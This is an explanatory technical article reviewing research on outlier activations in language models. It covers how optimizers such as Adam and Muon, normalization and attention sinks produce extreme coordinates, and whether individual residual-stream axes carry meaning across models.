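RMSProp, which scales each coordinate as Adam does but has no momentum, still gave a high kurtosis, while SGD with momentum gave a low one. Per-coordinate scaling therefore looks like the main cause, although momentum seems to add to it. The SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others. With momentum, SGD reached a better perplexity than Adam, so poor learning cannot explain its low kurtosis. He and colleagues avoided the difference in training time by comparing SGD and Adam on image classification with a simple MLP, where both learn at similar speeds. SGD again led to smaller outliers.

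### Adam in scrambled coordinates

Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam, which keeps Adam's adaptive scaling but applies it in different coordinates. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, calculates Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. In the earlier example, this calculation turns (3, 1) into (1.41, 0). The model's weights stay in their usual coordinates, so any axes that OrthoAdam favours are unrelated to those of the residual stream.

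The modified softmax adds 1 to the usual denominator, so a head's attention weights can sum to less than 1. A head with nothing useful to copy therefore need not attend to any token. Together, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax reduced kurtosis for tokens after the first from 162 to 3.1 in a 350-million-parameter GPT-2 and from 352 to 3.0 in one with 1.4 billion parameters. Perplexity was the same or slightly better.

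OrthoAdam did much less without the other changes. When trained with OrthoAdam, the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 from the table had a kurtosis of 323 using the ordinary softmax, 188 using LayerNorm, and 381 using an RMSNorm with a separate scale for each coordinate. In a Llama 2 model of the same size, kurtosis after the first token was 170 with OrthoAdam alone and 181 with the modified softmax alone. Only the combination reduced it, to 6.9. Kaul and colleagues describe excessive attention to the first token and outlier activations as unrelated problems that need separate remedies, which is hard to reconcile with the Llama result.

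The softmax's effect on kurtosis is also hard to reconcile with the symmetry argument. The failures with LayerNorm and RMSNorm make sense because their learned scales break the symmetry. But the softmax preserves it, since attention scores are the same in any rotated version of the model. If OrthoAdam scrambled the axes completely, kurtosis should be about 3 with either softmax. Perhaps the scrambling is incomplete. A dense orthogonal matrix that mixed all the entries of a 768 × 768 weight matrix would need about 350 billion entries. A practical version has to mix them in a more restricted way, which could leave some trace of the original axes.

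### Adam without large outliers

He and colleagues show that the architecture can suppress outliers even under Adam. Their Outlier Protected block removes the normalization layers before attention and the MLP. To keep training stable, it shrinks each layer's contribution to the stream and normalizes the queries and keys inside attention. With 1.2 billion parameters, it matched the perplexity of the standard design, 13.9. Kurtosis in the standard model peaked at over 1,000 in one layer, whereas the protected model stayed at or below about 20. With 7 billion parameters, the standard design averaged over 600 across layers and the protected one peaked below 10. (He and colleagues use the version of kurtosis that has a minimum of 1.)

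Normalization therefore contributes to outliers, even though removing only its dependence on the axes does little under Adam. He and colleagues trace the connection to the similarity between the activation vectors at different tokens. For n tokens and d coordinates, scaled so that the average squared value is 1, they derive

n²d · kurtosis + C = S

Here S is the sum of the squared inner products between all pairs of token vectors, including each vector with itself. C is the sum of the squared inner products, taken across tokens, between all pairs of different coordinates, and it measures how far those coordinates vary together. If the token vectors are all at right angles to each other, S is nd². If they are all the same, S rises to n²d², and kurtosis, C or both must be larger.

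Suppose two tokens both have the vector (1, 1). Then S is 16, the kurtosis is 1, and C is 8. If both vectors are instead (1.41, 0), S is still 16, but the kurtosis is 2 and C is 0. A 45-degree rotation turns one case into the other. It leaves S unchanged because the similarity of the tokens determines S, but it changes how much of S appears as kurtosis.

This suggests that the architecture may let a large component shared by many tokens build up, while Adam makes that component more likely to lie along an axis. In the standard 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer with kurtosis above 1,000 was also the one where the average similarity between tokens rose above 0.8, and kurtosis and similarity rose and fell together during training. He and colleagues note that the connection depends on whether the optimizer scales coordinates separately, and that the argument is not rigorous, since high similarity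 could increase C and leave kurtosis low.

Changing the optimizer also reduced outliers in the standard design. SOAP runs Adam in rotated coordinates, which it computes from the gradients and keeps updating during training. In a standard 125-million-parameter model, average kurtosis was 61.4 with Adam and 5.1 with SOAP. With the Outlier Protected block, it was 12.0 with Adam and 1.2 with SOAP. He and colleagues conclude that the extreme outliers in large language models come from an interaction between the usual placement of normalization and optimizers that scale each coordinate separately.

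### Muon and outlier-free pretraining

Muon, a newer optimizer, works on whole weight matrices. A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches different directions. Muon takes the running average of the gradient matrix and sets all its singular values to approximately 1, so the step is about equally strong in every direction present in the gradient. If the residual stream rotates, the step rotates with it.

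Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tested Muon in Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters. They also used a normalization with a single learned scale and added two learned matrices, one between the embedding and the residual stream and one before the unembedding. The table gives excess kurtosis after training on 100 billion tokens.

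| Optimizer for most matrices | Optimizer for embeddings | Normalization scales | Matrix after embedding | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | One per coordinate | No | 1,819 |
| Muon | Adam | One per coordinate | No | 1,575 |
| Muon | Adam | One per coordinate | Yes | 703 |
| Muon | Muon | One per coordinate | No | 361 |
| Muon | Adam | Single | No | 67 |
| Muon | Adam | Single | Yes | 0.04 |

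Muon alone barely helped, although Park and colleagues describe it as eliminating privileged bases. The results make sense if any remaining source of axis dependence can produce outliers. The per-coordinate scales are one such source, and the embedding table is another, because Adam still trains it and its columns correspond to the stream's coordinates. The extra matrix starts out orthogonal and separates the table's columns from the stream's coordinates, much like the rotations that Elhage and colleagues built into their models. Kurtosis fell to the level of a Gaussian only when all these sources were gone.

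The single scale made a far larger difference here than in the earlier experiments. It reduced excess kurtosis from 1,575 to 67 under Muon, but reduced kurtosis only from 230 to 140 in Kaul and colleagues' GPT-2 model, which was trained with Adam. This is probably because Adam also favours the axes in every weight matrix, so a single scale leaves most of the problem in place. The table omits one informative combination, Muon for all matrices with a single scale and no extra matrix. By the symmetry argument, its excess kurtosis should be about 0.

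Park and colleagues then trained the full combination on one trillion tokens, and kurtosis stayed low throughout. This is the best evidence so far that outliers are avoidable in a model of useful size. However, the study covered only one model size and did not compare Muon with SOAP or Shampoo, another optimizer that works on whole matrices.

*Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) compared six optimizers by training models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and measuring the ratio of the largest to the median absolute value in a vector. Muon gave the lowest ratio and Shampoo the highest. Singh's proof places Shampoo among the optimizers that respect rotations, so the results don't fit a simple rule that such optimizers prevent outliers. Higher learning rates increased the ratio for every optimizer.

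The experiment's design may explain part of the conflict. The models kept ordinary RMSNorm, whose learned scales depend on the axes. The published comparison of learning rates also uses the input to the last linear layer, where He and colleagues found outliers to be much less sensitive to the architecture than in earlier layers. Still, Shampoo's high ratio is a reason not to infer the state of a model's coordinates from which optimizer trained it.

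Developers already use optimizers like Muon to train large models. Kimi K2, which has one trillion parameters, was trained with a variant of Muon, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that both SOAP and Muon consistently outperformed AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, in multi-billion-parameter models trained on trillions of tokens. However, developers who use Muon typically train the embeddings with Adam, and the model Park and colleagues trained this way had an excess kurtosis of 1,575. Models trained with Muon may therefore have outliers much like those of older models.

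Switching to Muon after pretraining doesn't remove outliers that already exist. When *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared fine-tuning with Adam and with Muon on eight tasks, Muon gave lower activation kurtosis on four, slightly higher on two, and about the same on two. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) also found little benefit from applying Muon to a vision model pretrained with AdamW, although they measured the hidden layer of an MLP, where the architecture itself favours the axes. The symmetry argument explains the small benefit: an optimizer that respects rotations adds no preference for the axes, but nothing in that symmetry makes it remove a preference already in the weights.

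### Does the model need its special coordinates?

Quantization gives practical evidence that a model still works without its special axes. The earlier example vector has one coordinate at 20 and 1,279 ordinary Gaussian values. A simple four-bit scheme has 15 evenly spaced levels from −20 to 20. The levels are about 2.9 apart, so roughly 85 percent of the ordinary values round to zero. After a random rotation, the largest value is about 4, the levels are about 0.6 apart, and only about 20 percent of the values round to zero.

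Park and colleagues tested this on their Adam-trained model. Simple four-bit rounding gave it a perplexity of 14,476, which made it useless. With QuaRot's rotations the perplexity was 16.6, and with SpinQuant's learned rotations it was 14.9. The rounded model evidently kept the information once the rotations spread the large values across coordinates. In *KurTail*, Akhondzadeh, Bojchevski and colleagues choose rotations specifically to lower the kurtosis of a finished model.

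These results show that the outliers don't need to line up with the axes. A rotation keeps all the information in the vector, so the results don't show whether the model needs the outliers' contents. Models trained without outliers are better evidence on that point. After training on 100 billion tokens, Park and colleagues' outlier-free model averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks, against 41.5 for the Adam model, and its perplexity was slightly lower.

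How well a model withstands quantization is an unreliable measure of its outliers. He et al. found a strong correlation between the two in their 125-million-parameter models, but Vlassis et al. found almost none when they compared optimizers at 760 million parameters. Models trained with Muon had the smallest outliers but lost much more accuracy than Shampoo-trained models when quantized to four bits. Vlassis et al. suggest that most of the final error comes from earlier layers' errors growing as they pass through the network, and that the outliers in any one layer do not predict this growth.

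Adam may benefit from the ordinary axes. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found that Adam trains transformers worse under random rotations of the parameter space, while some structured rotations preserve or even improve its performance. Elhage and colleagues' rotated models trained normally, but their rotations affected only the connections between the layers and the residual stream. Rotations of the parameter space can also mix the weights of different MLP neurons, which have a privileged basis. Adam's advantage may therefore come partly from axes outside the residual stream, and the outliers may be a side effect.

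### What remains unexplained

The two-weight example shows that Adam depends on the axes, but not why it creates outliers. Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, which evens out the difference between them, yet thousands of such steps somehow make a few coordinates far larger than the rest. He and colleagues split the change in kurtosis at each step by powers of the learning rate and found that the higher-order terms drive the increase. This fits their finding that a lower learning rate reduces outliers, but they say there is still no mathematical theory that predicts outliers in realistic training.

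Adam also doesn't explain why a particular coordinate becomes the outlier. Singh notes that reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs only reorders or flips Adam's updates in the same way. If nothing else in the model distinguishes coordinate 17 from coordinate 900, the random initial weights or the order of the training data must determine which one becomes the outlier.

The role of attention is also unclear. One theory is that outliers arise because there must be a harmless place for heads to direct their attention, often the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. Park and colleagues found that their outlier-free model still had attention sinks, so sinks do not require outliers. Changes to attention can nevertheless reduce outliers under Adam. In one of He and colleagues' comparisons, adding a gate that can switch heads off reduced kurtosis from 25.6 to 4.5. But the gated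 model's kurtosis was 28.8 without dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training.

Rounding may also play a small part. Kaul and colleagues' GPT-2 model with single-scale normalization and SGD with momentum should have had a kurtosis of about 3, but it had 5.0. At a width of 768, chance would explain a deviation of only a few tenths, so something in training other than Adam or the learned scales must have distinguished the axes. A useful next experiment would be to train language models with Singh's version of Adam, which adapts a single step size instead of scaling each coordinate separately.

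## Do individual coordinates carry meaning?

An extreme coordinate may store information about the text, do a fixed job that the network depends on for any input, or be a useless by-product of training. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by deleting outliers or replacing them with constants, and most of the results point to fixed jobs. Nearly all the other coordinates in the stream are too similar in size for any to stand out, so testing them takes a different method. The best evidence on them comes from comparing separately trained models.

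### Disabling outlier dimensions in BERT

BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, learns to fill in missing words. It normalizes the stream after each layer adds to it, so the normalization's learned scales and offsets act on the stream itself. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, searched for coordinates whose scale and offset were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. They found two, numbers 308 and 381, in BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 768 coordinates. Setting their scales and offsets to zero in every layer holds both coordinates at zero and changes only 48 of the model's 110 million weights.

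The table gives the loss on masked words for four models of the BERT family. The random coordinates match the outliers in number.

| Model | Full model | Random coordinates disabled | Outliers disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |
| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |

The two coordinates in BERT-base also mattered for different tasks. After fine-tuning, disabling coordinate 308 lowered scores by 23.4 points on a test of sentence similarity but only 2.2 on one of grammatical acceptability. Disabling coordinate 381 lowered scores by 4.4 and 22.2 points on the same tests, respectively.

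These experiments show that the models relied on their outliers, but disabling a random coordinate is an imperfect control because it removes much less of the vector. BERT-base could also adapt to losing its outliers during fine-tuning. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both coordinates beforehand, no task lost more than 2.9 points. They also found that two published copies of BERT-base had outliers in different positions and with different signs, so the index 308 is specific to one copy.

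### The link to token frequency

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, replicated the damage from disabling the two coordinates and found that the size of each coordinate's value at a token correlated with how common that token was in the pretraining data. The correlation was far stronger than at random coordinates. For 381, it peaked in the middle layers, where disabling the coordinate also did the most harm. For 308, it peaked in the early layers, but disabling the coordinate harmed word prediction most in the late ones, so frequency cannot fully explain what 308 does.

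The outliers also affected attention. In the intact model, many heads attend from every position to the same few tokens, often punctuation or the separator that marks the end of a text segment. When Puccetti and colleagues disabled the outliers, this pattern vanished, which they suggest may explain the drop in performance.

One experiment tested whether token frequency causes outliers by training three medium-sized BERT models from the same initial weights. The first model's training text had a separator after every sentence, and the second's had about a tenth as many separators. The third's also had a separator after every sentence, but many frequent words were replaced by random rare ones. Accuracy was measured on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Disabling the outlier whose removal did the most damage reduced accuracy from 79.6 to 66.9 percent in the first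 model and from 79.2 to 47.4 in the second, but only from 76.8 to 74.4 in the third.

Flattening the word frequencies nearly removed the effect. However, the altered text also made the third model worse overall, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the difference. The second model fits their explanation less well because it saw far fewer of the very frequent separators yet depended more on its outlier. The outlier whose removal did the most harm was coordinate 378 in the first two models and 362 in the third. Because all three started from the same weights, the training data must help determine which coordinate becomes an outlier.

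### A constant push towards common words

*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) stud
ied the last layer of eight newer models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The unembedding matrix turns this layer's values into logits. The paper counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median size over 50,000 passages was within the top 1 percent of all values. Each model had between 4 and 38 such coordinates out of several thousand.

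Pythia-12B had 36 outlier coordinates. Setting them to zero reduced its accuracy at predicting the next word from 43.0 to 34.3 percent, whereas zeroing 36 random coordinates made almost no difference. When the researchers kept only the outliers and zeroed everything else, accuracy was 4.7 percent, and the model predicted "the" for about 15,000 of the 50,000 passages.

A logit is a sum over coordinates, so the outliers' share of it can be calculated. In Pythia-12B, the outliers added about 5 to the logit for "the", even in passages where the model correctly predicted "States". In those passages, the other 5,084 coordinates raised the logit for "States" relative to "the" by enough to outweigh this. The outliers therefore act much like a constant that raises the logits of common words, which is a sensible starting point because a few words make up so much of any text. Early in training, the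 model already predicted common words too often but had almost no outliers. The outliers became the source of this boost after about 3,000 to 4,000 training steps.

Five of the eight models followed this pattern. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outliers' contributions to the words they favoured roughly cancelled out, and zeroing the outliers reduced performance by less than half a percentage point. Zeroing them in StableLM-12B reduced performance by 19 points, but its outliers did not favour any identifiable set of words.

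Puccetti and colleagues found the reverse in BERT, where disabling outliers made common words more likely. Macocco and colleagues point to differences in the type of model and in the definition of an outlier. The interventions also differ. Zeroing a coordinate in every layer damages the whole computation, and a badly damaged model may predict common words more often, whereas zeroing it at the last layer removes only its direct effect on the logits. Even there, zeroing removes both the coordinate's average value and its variation between passages. Replacing the coordinate with its average would remove only the variation, which would show whether the variation matters too.

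### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, ran that kind of test on a different group of outliers. They define a massive activation as a value above 100 that is also roughly 1,000 or more times the median size. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is around 2,600, while the median is 0.2. Coordinate 2533 is also the one that stood out in the query matrices of all 32 layers when Dewage and colleagues searched this model's weights.

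Massive activations differ from outlier dimensions, which are large at many tokens. By the definition in *LLM.int8()*, LLaMA2-7B has 10 outlier dimensions and LLaMA2-13B has 25, and none of them contains a massive activation.

The researchers changed the massive activations at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation run as usual.

| Model and measure | Original | Set to zero | Set to average |
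|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, perplexity | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-7B, mean task accuracy | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, perplexity | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| LLaMA2-13B, mean task accuracy | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |

Setting a value to its average keeps its size but removes any information it carried about the particular text. The model depends on these values being huge, but evidently not on their variation, which is small anyway. The largest value in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Massive activations therefore act as biases, the constant terms that a network adds regardless of its input. However, the test covers only a few tokens. At all others, coordinates 1415 and 2533 have ordinary values, which could still carry content.

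### Where the huge values come from

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced these values in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add them to the residual stream, and they stay there until blocks near the end of the network cancel them by adding similar values with the opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that they appear abruptly in one layer. After that layer, the affected vectors keep a stable direction, which makes the model's representations less varied.

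In Llama 2 7B, an early MLP produces the large coordinates. MLPs in these models compute two linear projections of the input, pass one through a nonlinearity, and multiply the results. For the affected tokens, the nonlinearity changes its input very little, and both projections respond to nearly the same direction, so the output grows with the square of the input's component along that direction. This one direction triggers all the affected coordinates, which explains why they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

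*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes part of this account, reporting that the assumption about the nonlinearity holds in only a few models. It instead identifies a single channel whose value determines whether the block produces massive activations. On either account, the trigger has little to do with the meaning of the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every vocabulary entry as the first token in seven models, and over 98 percent produced massive activations. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed matrix to it in every prompt, which moves it towards the trigger direction.

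The values can become too large for a common 16-bit format to store. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how those in Gemma 3 exceeded the format's maximum of about 65,500 and turned into infinities.

### How an attention head can do nothing

Normalization turns these huge values into a signal that attention heads can use. In LLaMA2-7B, the two values average 2,557 and −1,507, which gives the vector a length of about 2,968. Ignoring its learned scales, RMSNorm multiplies each of the 4,096 coordinates by √4,096 / 2,968, or about 0.022. The two huge values become 55 and −32, while an ordinary value of 0.2 becomes 0.004. Almost everything specific to the token shrinks to near zero, so the next layer receives nearly the same vector whether the first word was "Summer" or "Winter".

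Attention heads can then learn to recognize this vector. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. If the token with the constant vector gets a score of 3 and each of 20 other tokens gets −2, softmax gives that token 88 percent of the attention. The token then acts as an attention sink. The head copies almost the same vector from it every time, so the head adds little more than a constant to the stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, the contributions from these tokens were nearly identical at every position and similar across inputs.

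If sinks exist because attention weights must add up to 1, then relaxing that constraint or giving heads something else to attend to should remove them. Kaul and colleagues found that a modified softmax, which lets the weights add up to less than 1, reduced the first token's share of attention from 46 to 4 percent. They also trained a model in which the first ten tokens could all attend to one another, and the fifth token became the sink instead. The first token therefore seems to be the usual sink because it is the only one visible from every position. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head in a small GPT-2 model its own learned constant to attend to, and the massive activations disappeared with no loss of performance.

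Attention sinks and massive activations often occur together, but neither requires the other. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design or training at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common sinks are.

| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
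| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function on each coordinate instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| No training on predictions at early positions | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The bounded function gave the model many sinks without massive activations, and training only on predictions with a long context gave it enormous activations with few sinks. The gate nearly eliminated both, which suggests that models normally use sinks in place of a gate to switch heads off. In every case, perplexity stayed about the same or improved. LLaMA2-7B collapses without its massive activations because it learned to use them, but a model that learns another solution doesn't need them.

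### Content or housekeeping?

Massive activations clearly support the model's internal workings rather than carry meaning. The same is mostly true of the last-layer outliers that Macocco and colleagues studied, at least in the five models where they push predictions towards common words. Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier coordinates in general correspond to no meaningful feature, since the same ones are extreme for every input.

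Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, argue that some outlier coordinates carry meaning. They fine-tuned eight small models on five binary classification tasks, then tried to classify each input by applying a cutoff to the single coordinate with the highest variance. In GPT-2, this gave an average accuracy of 79.7 percent, against 81.9 percent for the full model. In Pythia-410M, the single coordinate matched the full model on one task, at 91.4 percent. The method worked much worse in BERT, averaging 69.4 percent against the full model's 83.6 percent.

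The disagreement is partly about which coordinates count as outliers. Rudman and colleagues chose coordinates for their variance, so a coordinate that stayed at 2,600 for every text would not qualify. Fine-tuning also trains a model to make the answer easy to read from its final layer, which is easier to do with a coordinate that already varies a lot. The results show that an outlier can hold task information after fine-tuning, but not that it held much before. Accuracy generally rose with a coordinate's variance, but Rudman and colleagues did not compare the coordinates with rotated axes, so a random direction might have worked nearly as well.

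### Do ordinary coordinates recur between models?

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested all the coordinates together. If a model's axes are arbitrary, its individual coordinates should resemble those of another model no more than randomly rotated axes do. The study covered 12 models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters: four GPT-2 models, two from Llama 3.2, one each from Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Pythia, and three Mamba models, which use a different architecture without attention.

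The researchers gave the models 627 sentences and averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each sentence, so every coordinate had one value per sentence. They then compared pairs of models.

1. For each coordinate of the target model, find the coordinate of the source model whose values correlate with it most strongly, either positively or negatively. This step uses 60 percent of the sentences.
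2. Measure the correlation between the matched coordinates on a separate 20 percent of the sentences, and average over all the target's coordinates.
3. Rotate the source model's axes gradually, from no rotation to a fully random one, and repeat the matching at each stage. Average the results over ten random rotations.
4. Use gradient descent to find the rotation that gives the best matches, with the remaining 20 percent of the sentences to decide when to stop.

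Coordinate 17 in one model can match any coordinate in another, as long as the two respond to the sentences in a similar way. Suppose two models store the same two independent, equally variable quantities, one per coordinate. Their best-match correlation is 1. If we rotate one model by 45 degrees, each of its coordinates becomes an equal mixture of the two quantities, and the correlation falls to 0.71.

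The comparison paired Pythia-160M with each of the other models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation, a difference of 0.021 (95 percent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). Rotation lowered the correlation in all 12 pairs. The two Pythia models had the highest correlation, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it did for the other pairs.

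If the models had 768 independent coordinates with equal variance, a random rotation would reduce even a perfect match to about 0.12. The rotated score is higher, at 0.25, because real coordinates vary together, so almost any axis picks up some of the variation that the models share. Most of the measured agreement therefore comes from this shared variation, and the choice of axes adds a little more.

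### Brain responses and linguistic features

de Varda and colleagues applied the same method to brain scans of people reading the 627 sentences in two experiments. The targets were now voxels, small volumes of brain tissue, in regions that respond to language. A full rotation reduced the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, or by about 17 and 27 percent. All 12 models scored lower after rotation in both experiments. The percentages are large because the starting correlations are so small, which is partly due to noise. The selected voxels' responses to the same sentences in different sessions had an average correlation of only 0.09 in one experiment and 0.13 in the other.

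Agreement with other models or brains shows that an axis recurs, but not what it represents, so the researchers also used targets with a known linguistic meaning.

| Target | Original minus rotated | Models with a positive difference | Score with the learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
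| Correct or incorrect categories, such as caterpillars as insects or as gems | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Ratings of words on six senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Ratings of words for pleasantness, arousal and control | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

These properties were also easier to read from a few coordinates in the original axes. In all 12 models, the weights of a linear probe fitted to predict each property were concentrated on fewer coordinates in the original axes than after random rotations.

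The learned rotation beat the original axes for every model and every target, usually by much more than the original axes beat random ones. The gap was smaller for the brain data. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the original axes "partially canonical", meaning better than arbitrary axes but well short of the best available. They note that earlier work found the original axes of vision networks to be much closer to the optimum.

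The learned rotation is a demanding standard because a rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 adjustable numbers, and it only has to turn one axis in the right direction to match a single property. A single rotation fitted to all the linguistic properties together did equally well, but those properties amount to only 23 targets, which leaves hundreds of axes free. The gap is good evidence that these properties mostly lie along mixtures of coordinates. It doesn't rule out that many other coordinate axes line up with properties nobody tested.

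### Could outliers or Adam explain the result?

Extreme values could give the original axes a false advantage, so the study takes two precautions. It leaves out the first token of every sentence, and the last if it is punctuation or a special token, because their enormous vectors had inflated the results. It also rescales every coordinate to the same variance. Otherwise, a coordinate with huge variance would dominate every rotated axis, so the rotated axes would all be much alike and would match other models poorly. The rescaling helps only if it happens before the rotation, and the study describes the steps in that order.

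Even with these controls, a few unusual coordinates could contribute to the advantage, because the matching procedure allows one source coordinate to be the best match for many target coordinates. For instance, if both models have coordinates that track word frequency, a handful of them could produce much of the advantage. Removing each model's outlier dimensions and repeating the analysis would test this.

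The architecture alone contributes little. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models trained from different seeds, at five sizes and 29 points in training. The average advantage of the original axes rose from 0.003 before training, which was not distinguishable from zero, to 0.014 by the end, and most of the increase came late. Overall similarity between the models, measured in a way that ignores rotation, followed a different course, so growing similarity alone doesn't explain the increase. Across layers, the difference was positive in all 32 combinations of target and depth, and statistically significant in 28. The Mamba models gave similar results, so attention isn't necessary for the effect.

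A shared optimizer could be the cause, since developers have trained nearly all language models of this generation with Adam or its variants. Adam could make features line up with the axes slightly more often than chance, though it can't determine what a coordinate represents. If two models learn many of the same features from similar text, some of their coordinates would then match. De Varda and colleagues suggest that this alignment comes through the MLPs, whose neurons do have a privileged basis. A coordinate that gets most of its input from a few neurons may come to represent what those neurons respond to. De Varda and colleagues did not test other optimizers. Under the symmetry argument, the advantage would vanish if the source model's training did not favor its axes, so Park and colleagues' outlier-free model would be a good one to test.

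### How an effect can be consistent and still small

A difference can be consistent across pairs and still matter little if it is small compared with the whole score. The confidence interval implies that the difference of 0.021 had a standard deviation of about 0.009 across pairs, so nearly every pair should show a positive difference. The variation is small because each score averages over hundreds of coordinates, four layers and ten rotations. But the shared variance, which is the square of the correlation, is only about 7 percent for the original axes and 6 percent for the rotated ones.

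The p-value of 0.0005 is the probability that 12 differences would all have the same sign by chance (2 in 4,096). It doesn't depend on the size of the differences, so a difference of 0.0001 in every pair would have given the same p-value. The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent, although they all include Pythia-160M and use the same sentences.

The same average could also come from very different patterns. Every coordinate might match better than a rotated axis by 0.021, or 5 percent of them might match better by 0.42 and the rest no better. In the second case, those few coordinates would be well worth studying individually. The distribution of scores across coordinates would show which pattern is closer to the truth.

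## Is most activity squeezed into a few dimensions?

A model's vectors might also vary mostly within a few directions that mix many coordinates, a pattern that survives any rotation of the model.

The usual way to look for it is principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the average vector from a set of activations and finds the direction along which the results vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The variances along these principal components are the eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix. The participation ratio (PR) turns them into an effective dimension:

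PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²)

If a stream with three dimensions has variances 4, 1 and 1, the PR is 6² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 2. Variances of 2, 2 and 2 would give 3, and variances of 6, 0 and 0 would give 1. As *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) explains, the PR equals the stream's width when all directions vary equally and 1 when only one direction varies. Some studies instead report the effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares. It gives small variances more weight than the PR does, so it is 2.4 in the first example.

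### What one coordinate or one token can do

The PR squares the eigenvalues, so the largest ones dominate it. If 1,280 independent coordinates each have a variance of 1, the PR is 1,280. If the standard deviation of one coordinate rises to 100, its variance is 10,000 and the PR is 11,279² / 100,001,279, or about 1.3. The activations now look nearly one-dimensional, although the other 1,279 coordinates vary as much as before. Even a standard deviation of 20 would lower the PR to about 17.

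An outlier has this effect only if it varies. PCA subtracts the average, so a coordinate that equals 100 at every token becomes zero. Some measures of compression skip that step, and then a large constant also counts as a dominant direction.

A single token can do the same. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations give the first token's vector a length of about 2,968. If the ordinary values are roughly Gaussian with a median size of 0.2, a typical vector has a length of about 19. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the first token then has about 24 times as much squared length as the other 1,023 combined. One direction therefore accounts for at least 96 percent of the total squared length, however varied the other vectors are.

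### Compression in the middle layers

This calculation explains much of the compression valley, a pattern in many language models where the activations seem to collapse into very few directions in the middle layers and spread out again near the end. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) tracks such a bottleneck using the effective rank across token positions. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) reports that entropy fell almost to zero in the middle layers of a standard model, but a model whose middle layers used only part of the stream avoided the collapse.

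In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trace the valley to massive activations. They put the vectors of all the tokens in a text into one matrix, without subtracting the average, and calculate what share of the total squared length lies along each of the matrix's main directions. The entropy of these shares is zero if all the squared length lies along one direction.

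Their theorem gives a lower limit for the largest share. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, R the total squared length of all the others, and α the fraction of R that lies along the first token's direction. That direction captures all of M and also αR. The best possible direction must capture at least as much, so its share is at least

(M + αR) / (M + R)

If M = 24R, the share is at least 96 percent even when α is zero. In Pythia-410M, the resulting limit on entropy almost matched the measured entropy in the middle layers, so the first token accounts for nearly all the compression there.

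Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematical word problems. The first token's vector grew 1,000 to 10,000 times longer in the same layers where entropy fell, and the layer-to-layer changes in length and entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. Near the end of the network, the other tokens' vectors grew to a comparable length, and entropy rose again. Gemma 7B reached the same imbalance by starting with long vectors for all tokens and shrinking every one except the first token's.

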